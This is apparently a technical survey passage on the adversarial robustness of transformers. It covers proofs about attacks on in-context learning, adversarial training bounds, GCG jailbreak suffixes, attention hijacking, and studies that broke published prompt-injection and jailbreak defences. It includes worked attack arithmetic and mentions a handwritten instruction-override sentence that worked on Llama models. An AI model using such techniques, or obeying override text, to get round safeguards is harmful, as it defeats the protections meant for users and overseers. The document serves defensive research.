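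With suitable weights, a BERT with n layers can provably solve every problem that needs up to n − 2 rounds of forward chaining. In the proof's construction, the first layer parses the text, and each later layer carries out one round. A standard BERT programmed with these weights answered every problem of up to ten rounds correctly.

Then they trained BERT on examples generated in two ways. The "rules first" method picks rules and facts at random and works out which propositions follow. The "labels first" method decides at random which propositions should be true and then picks rules and facts that agree with that choice. Either method can produce any problem in the space. The table shows accuracy in percent by the number of rounds a problem needs. Guessing would score about 50.

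| Trained on | Tested on | 0 rounds | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rules first | rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| rules first | labels first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| labels first | labels first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| labels first | rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Training on a mixture of both didn't fix the problem. That model scored 95.6% on new six-round problems from the mixture, but 55.2% on problems from a slightly altered version of the labels-first method that allowed more alternative proofs.

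Zhang and colleagues traced part of the failure to the number of rules. In the rules-first data, the query was provable in about 50% of problems with 38 rules and 93% of those with 80, so a model could often guess the answer by counting the rules. Problems with more rules tend to have more provable propositions in other datasets too, because adding a rule can never make a provable proposition unprovable. When Zhang and colleagues removed the correlation between rule count and provability for problems with up to 80 rules, accuracy on six-round labels-first problems rose from 57.3% to 68.1%.

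Removing every such clue is impractical. Balancing the answers for problems with 15 facts would have required generating at least 5.5 times as much data and discarding the surplus. Also balancing for the average length of the rules raised this to 20 times, and adding the number of rules raised it to 56. There may also be more complicated clues that nobody has thought of.

### Training on the intermediate steps

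BERT had to compress up to six rounds into one pass, whereas the Logicbreaks reasoners produce each state in turn, and this difference matters a great deal. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with a text-generating transformer trained to write out the forward-chaining steps before answering. A model trained only on rules-first problems then scored 1.0 on those and 0.999 on labels-first problems. They stress that this is still not exact. An error rate of one in a thousand may be harmless for a typical user, but an attacker can search for the inputs that fail.

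Even a model that answers immediately can do much better than BERT did in 2022. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) added pairs of problems with nearly identical surface statistics and opposite answers, which cut the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.28 to 0.02. They also trained the same network to give direct answers and written derivations side by side, with a mask that hid each from the other. In eight-layer models trained on rules-first problems, this joint training raised the accuracy of direct answers on labels-first problems by about 19 percentage points. The paired problems added about seven points with joint training but gave no clear benefit without it.

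Increasing the layers from 8 to 128 closed the gap between direct answers and written derivations on problems of up to six rounds, although the BERT construction needs only eight layers for six rounds. Written derivations remained better on problems that needed more rounds than any in training.

Vompa and Tammet also tested whether a linear classifier could use the network's internal vectors to predict which intermediate propositions were provable. The classifier was more accurate on deeper models, which they interpret as traces of forward chaining. They caution that the models are small and the data is synthetic, that some shortcuts remain, and that a model may learn more than one algorithm.

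A model can also learn the steps but fail on unfamiliar names. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, trained ten-layer transformers on written forward-chaining derivations and then replaced the variable names with tokens absent from the training data. The models struggled, partly because they could no longer tell the new names apart. If Wᵢ and Wⱼ are the output vectors of two unused tokens, one step of gradient descent changes the distance between them so that

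$$\lVert W_i'-W_j'\rVert\le(1-\eta\rho+\eta r^2p)\,\lVert W_i-W_j\rVert .$$

Here η is the training step size, ρ is the strength of weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights), r is the maximum length of the network's final vector, and p is the highest probability the model gives to either token on the training data. As the model learns never to predict these tokens, p approaches zero. Once r²p is smaller than ρ, every step brings the two vectors closer together. The proof covers plain gradient descent, but Lazić and colleagues observed the same collapse with the optimiser that most developers use. They also found signs of it among 99 reserved tokens in Google's Gemma 3 models.

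Three changes together restored reliable reasoning with unseen names: an architecture that makes copying easier, more varied names in the training data, and token vectors that were either frozen or periodically reset. The Logicbreaks reasoners largely avoid the problem because every proposition can take every role during training.

Horn rules also contain no negation, which may make them easier to learn than many real instructions. *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that transformers trained on a wider propositional logic learned general representations of variables and binary operators, but not of negation.

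### Why training can miss weights that exist

Even when training starts from correct weights, it may not keep them. György and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Guy Van den Broeck, who also worked on the BERT study. He started with a transformer whose weights solved a logical reasoning problem exactly, and found that further training on examples of that problem could make its solution inexact. The standard training loss rewards a model for becoming more confident on the examples it sees, so training can keep changing weights that already give the right answers.

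Random examples may also fail to identify the correct rule. György and colleagues consider a learner that has to decide whether the first of two 32-bit numbers is at least as large as the second. The rule "strictly larger" gives a different answer only when the numbers are equal, which happens in about one random pair in four billion. Until such a pair turns up, both rules fit the data, and a learner with no reason to prefer one may learn the wrong one. An attacker can then cause an error by entering the same number twice.

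Better-chosen training data can help. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a transformer with linear attention that learns to follow a chain of n links and is rewarded only for its final answer. If a fixed share of the training examples is simple enough, the model learns to take the correct next step with probability at least 1 − ε on any test distribution the theorem allows. The number of training steps needed grows at most in proportion to n²/ε², so halving the permitted error rate can make training four times as long. Unlike the expressivity theorems, this result guarantees what the model learns in training. But following a chain is like applying rules that each have one premise, and the theorem assumes inputs of the proper form, so it doesn't cover suffixes made of arbitrary vectors.

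## What adversarial training achieves in linear transformers

The learned reasoners had no guarantee against an attacker. Theorists can calculate such guarantees for a simpler task, in which a transformer with linear attention (attention without the softmax exponentials) infers a numerical rule from examples in its prompt. They can calculate how much damage a limited attacker can do and how much adversarial training reduces it. In adversarial training, developers attack the model while it learns and train it to answer correctly anyway.

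### Regression from examples in the prompt

Each prompt contains n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a query x_q, where each x is a vector of d features and each y is a number. A hidden weight vector w, different for every prompt, determines the labels through yᵢ = w·xᵢ. The model has to predict w·x_q. It receives the matrix

$$E=\begin{pmatrix}x_1&\cdots&x_n&x_q\\ y_1&\cdots&y_n&0\end{pmatrix},$$

and its prediction is the number that its output has in place of the zero.

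Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, analyse a single layer trained by gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The prediction of the trained layer simplifies to

$$\hat y=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,x_i^\top W x_q,$$

where W is a matrix of learned weights. This amounts to one step of gradient descent on the examples, since a step that starts from zero gives a weight vector proportional to the sum of the yᵢxᵢ.

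In one dimension, W is a single number, which is close to 1 if the features have variance one and the training prompts were long. Suppose W = 1, the hidden weight is 2, and the examples are (1, 2), (−1, −2), (1, 2) and (−1, −2). Each product xᵢyᵢ is 2, so the average is 2. For the query 3, the model predicts 6, which is correct.

### One altered example

Now suppose an attacker wants the prediction to be −30 and can replace the last example. The other three products add up to 6, so the new product p must satisfy 3(6 + p)/4 = −30, which gives p = −46. The attacker can keep the feature and write (−1, 46), or keep the label and write (23, −2).

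Anwar and colleagues prove that an attacker can force any prediction by replacing one example, in any number of dimensions and at every stage of training. The attacker can make either the example's features or its label look ordinary, but may have to make the other extreme.

Their theorem concerns models trained without attacks, but the same calculation works for every W, provided Wx_q is not zero. Adversarial training therefore can't protect a model of this form from an attacker who may write any number, unless the model learns to ignore the examples.

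Against a limited attacker, the formula gives a guarantee. If the attacker can shift the last feature by at most 1, it stays between −2 and 0. Its product with the label −2 then lies between 0 and 4, and the prediction between 4.5 and 7.5. More generally, if the attacker shifts the features of some examples by at most ε each, the prediction changes by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\lVert Wx_q\rVert}{n}\sum_{\text{altered } i}|y_i|.$$

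A smaller W tightens this limit, but it also makes the predictions on honest prompts too small.

### Deeper models with softmax attention

Anwar and colleagues also trained GPT-2-style transformers, most of them with eight layers, on prompts of 40 examples with 20 features each. No simple formula describes these models, so the researchers searched for attacks by gradient descent. Changing the features of one example usually brought the prediction close to the attacker's target, while changing only labels generally took several examples. Attacks calculated for the linear model disrupted the deeper models' predictions but could not move them to the target. This suggests the deeper models do something other than a single gradient step.

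The researchers trained the models against attacks that altered one or three examples per prompt, using five gradient steps to find each attack, and tested them against stronger attacks of 100 steps. Models trained against three altered examples became much more resistant to attacks that altered seven. Resistance to altered labels carried over only modestly to altered features, and vice versa. Training against altered labels moderately reduced accuracy on unaltered prompts, while training against altered features reduced it very little.

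Adversarial training also worked when it was added late. Models trained normally for 500,000 steps and then adversarially for 100,000 were about as robust as models trained adversarially from the start for 500,000 steps.

A softmax model with several layers can in principle recognise an example like (−1, 46) as an outlier and discount it, which the one-layer linear model cannot do. However, resistance was measured only against this search.

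Longer prompts helped when a fixed number of examples were altered, but not when a fixed proportion were. The linear formula behaves the same way, because each of the n examples in the prompt contributes 1/n of the average.

### Training on short suffixes

*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who appends examples instead of replacing them. The attacker starts with M correct examples and may shift the features of each by at most ε. The model trains on adversarial suffixes of M_train examples and is then tested on suffixes of M_test examples.

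The attacker's best move is hard to calculate, so Fu and colleagues train the one-layer model on a simpler formula that is never smaller than the true loss under attack. This lets them calculate the final weights exactly. For uncorrelated features with variance one, W is the identity matrix multiplied by

$$c=\left(1+\frac{d+1}{n+M_{\text{train}}}+\frac{\varepsilon^2 d\,M_{\text{train}}^2}{(n+M_{\text{train}})^2}\right)^{-1}.$$

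The last term comes from the attacks and makes c smaller. With 20 features, 40 honest examples, a training suffix of 10 and ε = √20 (about the length of a typical feature vector), c is about 0.06, compared with 0.70 if ε is zero. The adversarially trained model's average prediction on an honest prompt is therefore about 6% of the correct answer. In this example, the model is robust largely because its predictions are close to zero whatever the prompt contains.

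The main theorem bounds the model's average squared error under attack. If ε grows in proportion to √d and neither suffix is much longer than the original prompt, the error is at most a constant multiple of

$$d+\frac{d^2}{n}+\left(\frac{n\,M_{\text{test}}}{M_{\text{train}}^2}\right)^2.$$

The suffix lengths appear only in the last term, as the fourth power of √M_test/M_train. If an attacker makes the suffix four times as long, the developer can therefore keep the bound unchanged by doubling the length of the training suffixes. Fu and colleagues conclude that training on suffixes of length proportional to √M is enough to defend against suffixes of length M.

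This conclusion is about how the bound grows, but the bound itself can be very large. With 100 honest examples, a test suffix of length 100 and a training suffix of length 10, the last term is 10,000. Reducing it to 1 would require a training suffix of length 100, the same length as the test suffix.

The bound also can't show that the trained model does better than one that ignores its prompt. Always predicting zero gives an average error of d/2 for features with variance one, under attacks of any length. Before Fu and colleagues simplify it, the bound is always above 2d. The trained model's error may be much lower than the bound, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

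### Short suffixes in language models

The case for training on short suffixes rests more on the paper's experiments with five chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Fu and colleagues used GCG to find suffixes for harmful requests, then trained the models to refuse those requests with the suffixes attached. They mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the models useful. They trained six versions of each model, with suffix lengths ranging from 5 to 50 tokens.

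They then attacked every version with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens, using 100 harmful requests and a language model as the judge. For GCG, the attack success rate correlated with √M_test/M_train in all five models, with coefficients above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every setting. It was also faster than training on long suffixes. For Vicuna, it took 13.8 hours, compared with 20.4 hours for 50-token suffixes.

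The correlation is better evidence for the general trend than for the square root, because any quantity that rises with the test length and falls with the training length would tend to correlate with the success rate too. For two other suffix attacks, the correlation was significant in only some of the models. Two more attacks almost always failed after training, so there was little variation in their success rates to explain.

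Fu and colleagues also tried two attacks that don't use suffixes. PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request, and DeepInception hides the request inside nested fictional scenes. The table lists the attack success rates (%) for each training suffix length.

| Attack | Model | No adversarial training | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Vicuna-7B | 84 | 53 | 42 | 55 |
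| PAIR | Qwen2.5-7B | 71 | 20 | 25 | 26 |
| DeepInception | Vicuna-7B | 76 | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepInception | Qwen2.5-7B | 89 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training on suffixes helped against both, but lengthening them did not steadily improve resistance to PAIR. This suggests that the bound, which depends only on suffix length, does not fully capture attacks that rephrase the request. The training also made the models somewhat less useful, although judges still rated their answers as about equal to or better than those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

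### Training on perturbed embeddings

Searching for token suffixes during training is slow, so many adversarial training methods instead shift the prompt's embeddings by small vectors, using gradients to find these vectors quickly. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) ask why this should help against attacks made of tokens.

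Fu and Wang add a trainable embedding matrix to the one-layer linear model. The attacker shifts the embedded examples during training and the original examples at test time. They prove a bound on the test error that falls as the shift allowed in training grows. The bound also depends on the embedding matrix's singular values (its stretching factors), and it is small when these are neither very large nor very small.

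This led them to add a penalty on the variance of the singular values when training real language models. In tests with six models and six jailbreak attacks, the penalty gave a better balance between resistance and usefulness than the original method. The proof only partly answers their question, because its test attacker still moves features continuously instead of choosing from a vocabulary.

### Misleading examples and the effect of depth

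An attacker may be able to mislead a model without false examples. GPT-2 completes "Rafael Nadal's best sport is" with "tennis", but it answers "basketball" if the prompt first repeats the true sentence "Rafael Nadal is not good at playing basketball" enough times. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, found that this took two repetitions for the 12-layer version, eight for the 24-layer and eleven for the 36-layer.

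To explain the trend, they study linear transformers that classify a query as +1 or −1. The hidden weight vector varies from prompt to prompt but stays near a fixed direction, which the model can memorise in training. The attacker fills the prompt with h copies of one example. This example resembles the query but lies on the boundary between the two classes and has the opposite label to the query.

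A linear transformer with L layers can carry out L steps of gradient descent, starting from the memorised direction. Li and colleagues show that the best step size is about 1/(nL), where n is the number of examples in a training prompt. They assume that all steps are equally large, on the grounds that changing the order of the steps doesn't change the result. This doesn't prove that equal steps are best. Under that assumption, and if n is large enough compared with hd, the error is at most

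$$c_1-c_2\left(1-\frac aL\right)^{L},\qquad a\approx\frac{hd}{n},$$

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants and the approximation ignores constant and logarithmic factors.

More hijacking examples raise the bound, while longer training prompts and more layers lower it. But the benefit of adding layers soon levels off. With a = 0.5, the power is 0.50 for one layer, 0.56 for two and 0.60 for eight, and it never exceeds 0.61. A deeper model takes more steps, but each is smaller, so the examples move it about as far in total as they move a shallower one.

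Li and colleagues' own linear transformers isolate the effect of depth, unlike the GPT-2 models, where the larger ones are also wider. The deeper linear transformers were more accurate under attack. But as the number of hijacking examples grew, accuracy at every depth fell towards 50%, which is no better than guessing.

Anwar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding layers to their softmax models. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' result, because only Anwar and colleagues' attacker could write arbitrary values. Adding layers may slow the effect of misleading but true examples without protecting against extreme ones.

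### Reaching the lowest possible error

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) compares an adversarially trained model with the best possible defence. The model classifies a query using labelled examples, and an attacker can shift the query by a limited distance but cannot alter the examples. In each task, the points of the two classes cluster around opposite centres. Tasks differ by a random rotation, so the model must use the examples to find out which directions matter.

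The best classifier for such a task depends on the attacker. If the features are uncorrelated, with means μᵢ for the positive class and variances λᵢ, the best classifier gives feature i the weight μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ), where τ is zero without an attacker and grows with the shift the attacker is permitted.

For example, suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Without an attacker, the best weights are 1 and 10, because the second feature is weak but very reliable. An attacker who can shift the query by 0.13 can cancel that feature. The best weights against this attacker are equal, which corresponds to τ = 0.1.

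| Weights | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 8% | 31% |
| 1 and 1 | 14% | 18% |

No classifier can do better than 18% against this attacker, and the price is a higher error on honest queries.

Kumano proves that adversarial training brings a linear transformer arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error, even on rotations absent from training. With T training tasks and n examples per prompt, the remaining gap is at most of order 1/√T + 1/n. The model needs enough layers. When the features are uncorrelated, it is sufficient to have one layer for each distinct variance among the features with nonzero means. The example above needs two. Ordinary training leaves a fixed gap whenever there are at least two such variances, however much data the model receives.

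The theorem assumes that training finds the best available weights. Kumano proves this for gradient flow only in a two-layer case where most of the weights are fixed. Robust prediction can also require more examples. Without an attacker, one example is enough to come within a given distance of the lowest possible error, but the number needed grows in proportion to √d when there is an attacker.

Experiments with six-layer softmax transformers on images showed a similar pattern. The models had to distinguish two image classes absent from their training data. On the Caltech-256 collection, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy under attack rose from 27.6% to 52.8%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%.

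Kumano's guarantee is the strongest of these results, but it covers only new tasks with the same means and variances as the training tasks. Jailbreaks often succeed because they look unlike anything in the safety training, so the guarantee may not apply to them.

### From regression to refusal

Fu and colleagues defend the comparison between appended examples and adversarial suffixes. If each token is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, replacing a padding token with another token moves the vector by √2. A limit on how far the attacker can move each example is therefore analogous to a finite vocabulary. They acknowledge that their attacker only tries to make the prediction wrong, whereas a jailbreak is meant to elicit particular harmful content.

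The larger difference is that a chat model must learn to refuse requests that it is often able to answer. In regression, the unaltered examples show the right answer, and a robust model's prediction stays close to it. The linear models have no equivalent of a prohibited output, or of recognising that a reworded request is still harmful.

The guarantees also require a limit on the number of examples the attacker controls, even if each change is small. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the attacker shifts the feature in (1, 2) down by 2 and appends copies of the result, (−1, 2). Each copy contributes −2 to the average instead of 2. Four copies reduce the prediction from 6 to 0, twenty make it −4, and as the suffix grows it approaches −6. Adversarial training that makes W smaller moves these predictions closer to 0 but doesn't change their signs, so a long enough suffix still reverses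 the prediction's sign. As with dilution in the hand-built reasoner, a cap on input length prevents this if enough of the permitted input consists of honest examples.

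## Tests on language models

A full language model receives its rules as sentences, and the attacker has to write in tokens, which have no direct equivalent of the negative entries that make the hand-built reasoner fail. Xue and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 and two Llama models fail in similar ways anyway. Many of the attacks worked, but the experiments give only weak evidence that the theory explains why. Later studies intervened on the internal computations of safety-trained models and offer better evidence about the mechanism.

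### Crafting recipes in GPT-2

Xue and colleagues put the Minecraft task into English, with recipes such as "If I have Wool, then I can create String". The model has to write one sentence for each item it can create, then state that it can't create anything else. They made three sets of prompts, with chains of at most one, three or five steps, and fine-tuned a separate GPT-2 model on each. All three models were at least 85% accurate on new prompts.

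They then used GCG to search for suffixes. Under the strict measure, an attack on a fact or rule succeeded only if the output left out the targeted steps and still contained the other expected ones. Under a looser measure, the targeted steps only had to be missing. The table gives success rates over 100 samples of each attack. It has no fact-amnesia results for one-step chains because that attack targets intermediate items.

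| Maximum steps | Rule suppression, strict | Rule suppression, loose | Fact amnesia, strict | Fact amnesia, loose | State coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.46 | – | – | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

This reverses the pattern in the small learned reasoners, where optimised suppression and amnesia almost always worked and coercion was the hardest. The design of the tests explains part of the reversal. For suppression and amnesia, GCG looked for one suffix that would work on five prompts at once. For coercion, it searched separately for each prompt, and the reply only had to begin with a particular false sentence, the same one for all 100 prompts. GCG was designed to force an opening like this. The perfect score shows that an attacker limited to tokens can make GPT-2 start with an unsound inference. It doesn't show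 that the theoretical coercion row works. That row is supposed to replace the whole proof state, and it failed even against the small reasoners.

The amnesia results also differ from the theory. When the attack targets wool, a successful output omits the sentence in which the player makes wool but still uses wool to make string. This would be impossible if the model had lost the fact that the player has wool. The output looks more like what a model would produce if wool were one of the starting items.

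### The words in the suffixes

Xue and colleagues see a link between their theory and the words in GCG's suffixes. In successful amnesia attacks, the suffix contained about two thirds of the tokens in the targeted item's name. For coercion, it contained 53% to 57% of the tokens in the target sentence's item names. When the researchers replaced these shared tokens with "and", only 22% to 25% of the amnesia attacks and 2% to 10% of the coercion attacks still worked. They argue that a random search of GPT-2's whole vocabulary would be unlikely to find so many of the relevant tokens.

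But the search could use only tokens that occur in the crafting dataset, which makes the overlap less surprising. GCG also follows gradients that make the target sentence more probable. Because language models tend to repeat words from their context, GCG could fill a suffix with the target's words even if the theory were wrong.

For amnesia, the overlap may be evidence against the theory. Xue and colleagues liken a word's presence in the suffix to a large positive entry in the theoretical attack, but the amnesia row has a large negative entry for the fact it erases. In the hand-built reasoner, a positive entry for wool would mean that the player has wool, which is consistent with the explanation that GPT-2 treats wool as a starting item.

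### Attention and probes

The theory suggests that an attacker can suppress a rule by drawing attention away from it. Xue and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 by recording, for each layer, the highest attention weight that any head gave to any token of the suppressed rule while the model wrote its answer. Across 100 successful attacks, this weight dropped most in the middle layers. In layer 8, it fell from 0.95 to 0.32 for one-step chains, from 0.95 to 0.18 for three steps and from 0.97 to 0.08 for five.

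These drops don't show that the loss of attention caused the failure. A model that writes "I have Wool, and so I can create String" presumably attends to the recipe as it does so, which gives a high maximum. A successful attack removes that sentence from the output, so the maximum would probably fall regardless of why the model omitted it. Testing for causation would require blocking or restoring the attention directly and checking whether the output changes.

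The researchers also tested whether GPT-2 represents a proof state as a list of yes-or-no entries, as the hand-built reasoner does. For each of four datasets, which had between 32 and 256 craftable items, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the internal vectors of each of GPT-2's 12 layers. The probes predicted the final proof state more accurately in deeper layers and less accurately when there were more items. When the prompt contained an adversarial suffix, the probes tended to recover the state the attacker wanted instead of the correct one.

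The probes read the last token's vector after the model had finished its derivation, when the text already listed the items. The vector may only summarise what the model has written, and after an attack that text reflects the attacker's target. The results show that the information is present in a simple form, but GPT-2 may not use it to choose the next step.

### Rules given to Llama models

Xue and colleagues used a smaller test for Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct because fine-tuning them would have required too much computation. They wrote 15 prompts on three topics, each with a rule about what to say. Under one rule, the model had to answer any question about sweet potatoes by saying that it only knows about regular potatoes. They chose harmless topics to limit the influence of safety training.

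The researchers tried GCG on five of the prompts, and it failed on four. A handwritten sentence telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions worked on all the examples. With this sentence in the prompt, the highest attention weight on the rule fell in most layers, for example from 0.98 to 0.44 in layer 16 of Llama-3 and from 0.99 to 0.80 in layer 17 of Llama-2. This comparison has the same weakness as the one for GPT-2, and it would also need a control with a harmless extra sentence.

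Xue and colleagues describe the connection between their theory and large models as "only correlational". Their tests also leave out refusals learned in training.

### How suffixes get past trained refusals

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif studied trained refusals directly in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025). They used GCG to produce 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small chat model from Google, and appended them to 741 harmful requests. GCG had optimised each suffix for a single request, but most also worked on more than 2% of the others, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

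Chat software places marker tokens before the model's reply. The attacker can't edit these tokens, but they can attend to the attacker's suffix. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked this attention in 1,000 successful attacks, nearly all of the attacks failed. Even when the researchers wrote an agreeable opening for the model's reply, the block defeated over 60% of attacks for most suffixes, so the suffix must do more than force the first few words of the reply.

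They also tried the reverse on 300 pairs of attacks, each with one successful and one failed attack on the same request. Copying the attention outputs at the marker tokens from the successful attack into the failed one restored the jailbreak in most pairs.

To measure a suffix's influence, they split the attention output at the last marker token into contributions from different parts of the prompt. If y is the total and y_S is the suffix's contribution, its dominance score is

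$$D_S=\frac{y_S\cdot y}{\lVert y\rVert^2}.$$

The scores of all parts add up to 1. For example, if the suffix contributes (4, 1) and everything else contributes (−1, 1), the total is (3, 2), and the scores are about 1.08 and −0.08. GCG suffixes scored over 1.5 times as high as other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreaks, while the harmful request contributed very little in the later layers.

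Suffixes with higher scores tended to work on more requests, with a correlation of 0.55 in the layer where this relationship was strongest. Ben-Tov and colleagues then changed the influence directly. When they modified the search to also reward suffixes that drew attention, the average share of requests on which a suffix worked rose from 11% to 21% in Gemma2. They also cut the strongest 1% of contributions from the user's text to the marker tokens to a tenth of their size. On a set of attacks chosen to succeed 60% of the time, this lowered the success rate to 9% in Gemma2, 16% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24% in Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on two tests of general usefulness fell by at most about two percentage points.

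This is much stronger evidence than the attention tables that a suffix can work by displacing the influence of other text, as the attention-suppression theorem suggests. But here the harmful request loses influence, whereas in the theorem the rule does. A trained refusal has no rule in the prompt to suppress. The request should trigger the refusal, so the closest equivalent in the logic is a premise that the reasoner fails to detect. The model can still answer the request, presumably because the tokens of its reply can attend to the request directly.

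Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreaks written in ordinary language in *At the Edge of Understanding*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a combination of a few "concepts" from a large learned list. They tested nearly 10,000 jailbreak prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and picked the 100 concepts most strongly correlated with success. Successful prompts activated 10.2 of these on average, compared with 5.3 for unsuccessful ones. Some difference was inevitable because they chose the concepts for their correlation with success, but successful prompts also activated more concepts overall.

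Harmless typos have the same effect. When 5% of the words in a set of exam questions contained a typo, Llama activated more concepts and its accuracy fell from 67% to 51%. The extra concepts therefore seem to indicate unfamiliar text in general. This points to a simpler explanation for some jailbreaks, which is that safety training doesn't carry over to prompts unlike those it covered. The small learned reasoners have a similar weakness if they are accurate only on familiar kinds of problems.

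Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned the model so that successful prompts would produce internal concepts closer to those of failed prompts. On 1,988 prompts left out of training, the success rate fell from 46% to 7%. The model lost almost no general ability and refused no more harmless requests than before. But these prompts came from the same collection as the training data. Ben-Tov and colleagues likewise tested their defence on existing suffixes. Neither result shows what would happen if an attacker designed new prompts with the defence in mind.

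### One forbidden word

A defence can fail because it defines harm poorly or because it doesn't enforce its definition. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) removed the first possibility by defining an output as unsafe exactly when it contains the word "purple". They tested three chat models with about 7 billion parameters each and assumed that the attacker knew the weights and the defence.

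The researchers first fine-tuned the models on pairs of answers with and without the word "purple". With the better of two training methods, the models avoided the word on every ordinary test question, including questions about mixing red and blue. With GCG suffixes added, the models avoided it at most 3.5% of the time. The researchers then trained the models on examples of these suffixes. The retrained models resisted all other suffixes made for the earlier version, but they avoided the word at most 8.7% of the time when GCG was used to find new suffixes for the retrained version.

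Training did make the attacks more expensive. For a Llama model with basic instruction training, the suffixes that worked became much longer:

| Version of the model | Suffix length (tokens) | Search steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before the defence | 20 | 100 |
| Fine-tuned to avoid the word | 100 | 500 |
| Also trained on suffixes | 300 | 2,300 |

The new search worked on Llama-2-chat, one of the other models, only after the researchers removed the prompt's usual chat format. Someone running the model can do this, but a user of a hosted chatbot normally can't.

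Kim and colleagues also added defences that act on the prompt. One paraphrased it, another placed examples of refusals before it, and a third rejected text to which a language model assigned a low probability. Attacks designed for each defence broke all three. No combination of model and defence avoided "purple" in more than 37.5% of cases.

A filter that blocks any output containing "purple" works perfectly, because it applies the definition directly. If the model spelled the word with spaces between the letters, the output would pass the filter, but it would also be safe under this definition. A filter for real harm must use an approximate definition, which can also block legitimate text. When Kim and colleagues used the classifier from HarmBench, a set of jailbreak tests, as an output filter, it rejected 64% of one model's answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions.

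### Attacks designed for published defences

Researchers continued to publish defences that they had tested mainly against old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of these defences, choosing an attack for each. They used gradient methods, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write better attacks, and an automated search that repeatedly altered promising prompts. They also ran a competition with over 500 human participants.

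Most of the defences originally had reported attack success rates close to zero. The table shows the rates for some of the new attacks. Most of the defences are meant to stop prompt injection, and only RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly target jailbreaks.

| Defence | Method | Success of new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks the trusted text | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after outside data | above 95% |
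| RPO | adds an optimised safety prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | trains the model on adversarial examples | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model on adversarial examples | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | classify text as safe or unsafe | above 90% |
| PIGuard | classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| MELON | repeats the run with a different request and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

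In an older test, a fixed set of attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, while the new search succeeded 96% of the time on the same tasks. On a selection of tasks and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human participants together found a successful attack for every case.

Apart from Model Armor, a proprietary Google product, the classifiers in the table are small networks based on BERT. They are much smaller than the models they protect, as in the theorem about filters with less computing power than the model. But the attacks worked without the cryptographic puzzles used in that proof. Many of the successful texts looked like routine instructions, so a classifier could block them only by also blocking much more innocent text. After each attempt, the automated attack received the classifier's confidence score, which a real attacker may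 not have.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and state that they wanted to find out whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. Their results are therefore evidence that successful attacks exist, but say little about how much effort those attacks take. The researchers still recommend detectors as one part of a defence because detectors stop less sophisticated attacks.

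### Deployed systems

Companies usually combine several safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested such systems since 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. AISI uses this term for techniques that override the safeguards across a range of harmful requests.

The effort needed to find an attack varied widely. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the newer one. Davies (2025), an AISI researcher, gave the times as about 10 minutes and 7 hours in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. The comparison covers only two models and one especially well-protected area, so it doesn't show a general rate of progress. In another comparison from the talk, a jailbreak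 for biological misuse took 5 hours, while one for other harmful content took 10 minutes.

Davies also reports that a model's general ability accounts for only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks. He attributes the improvement to developers' work on safeguards. Models with openly released weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

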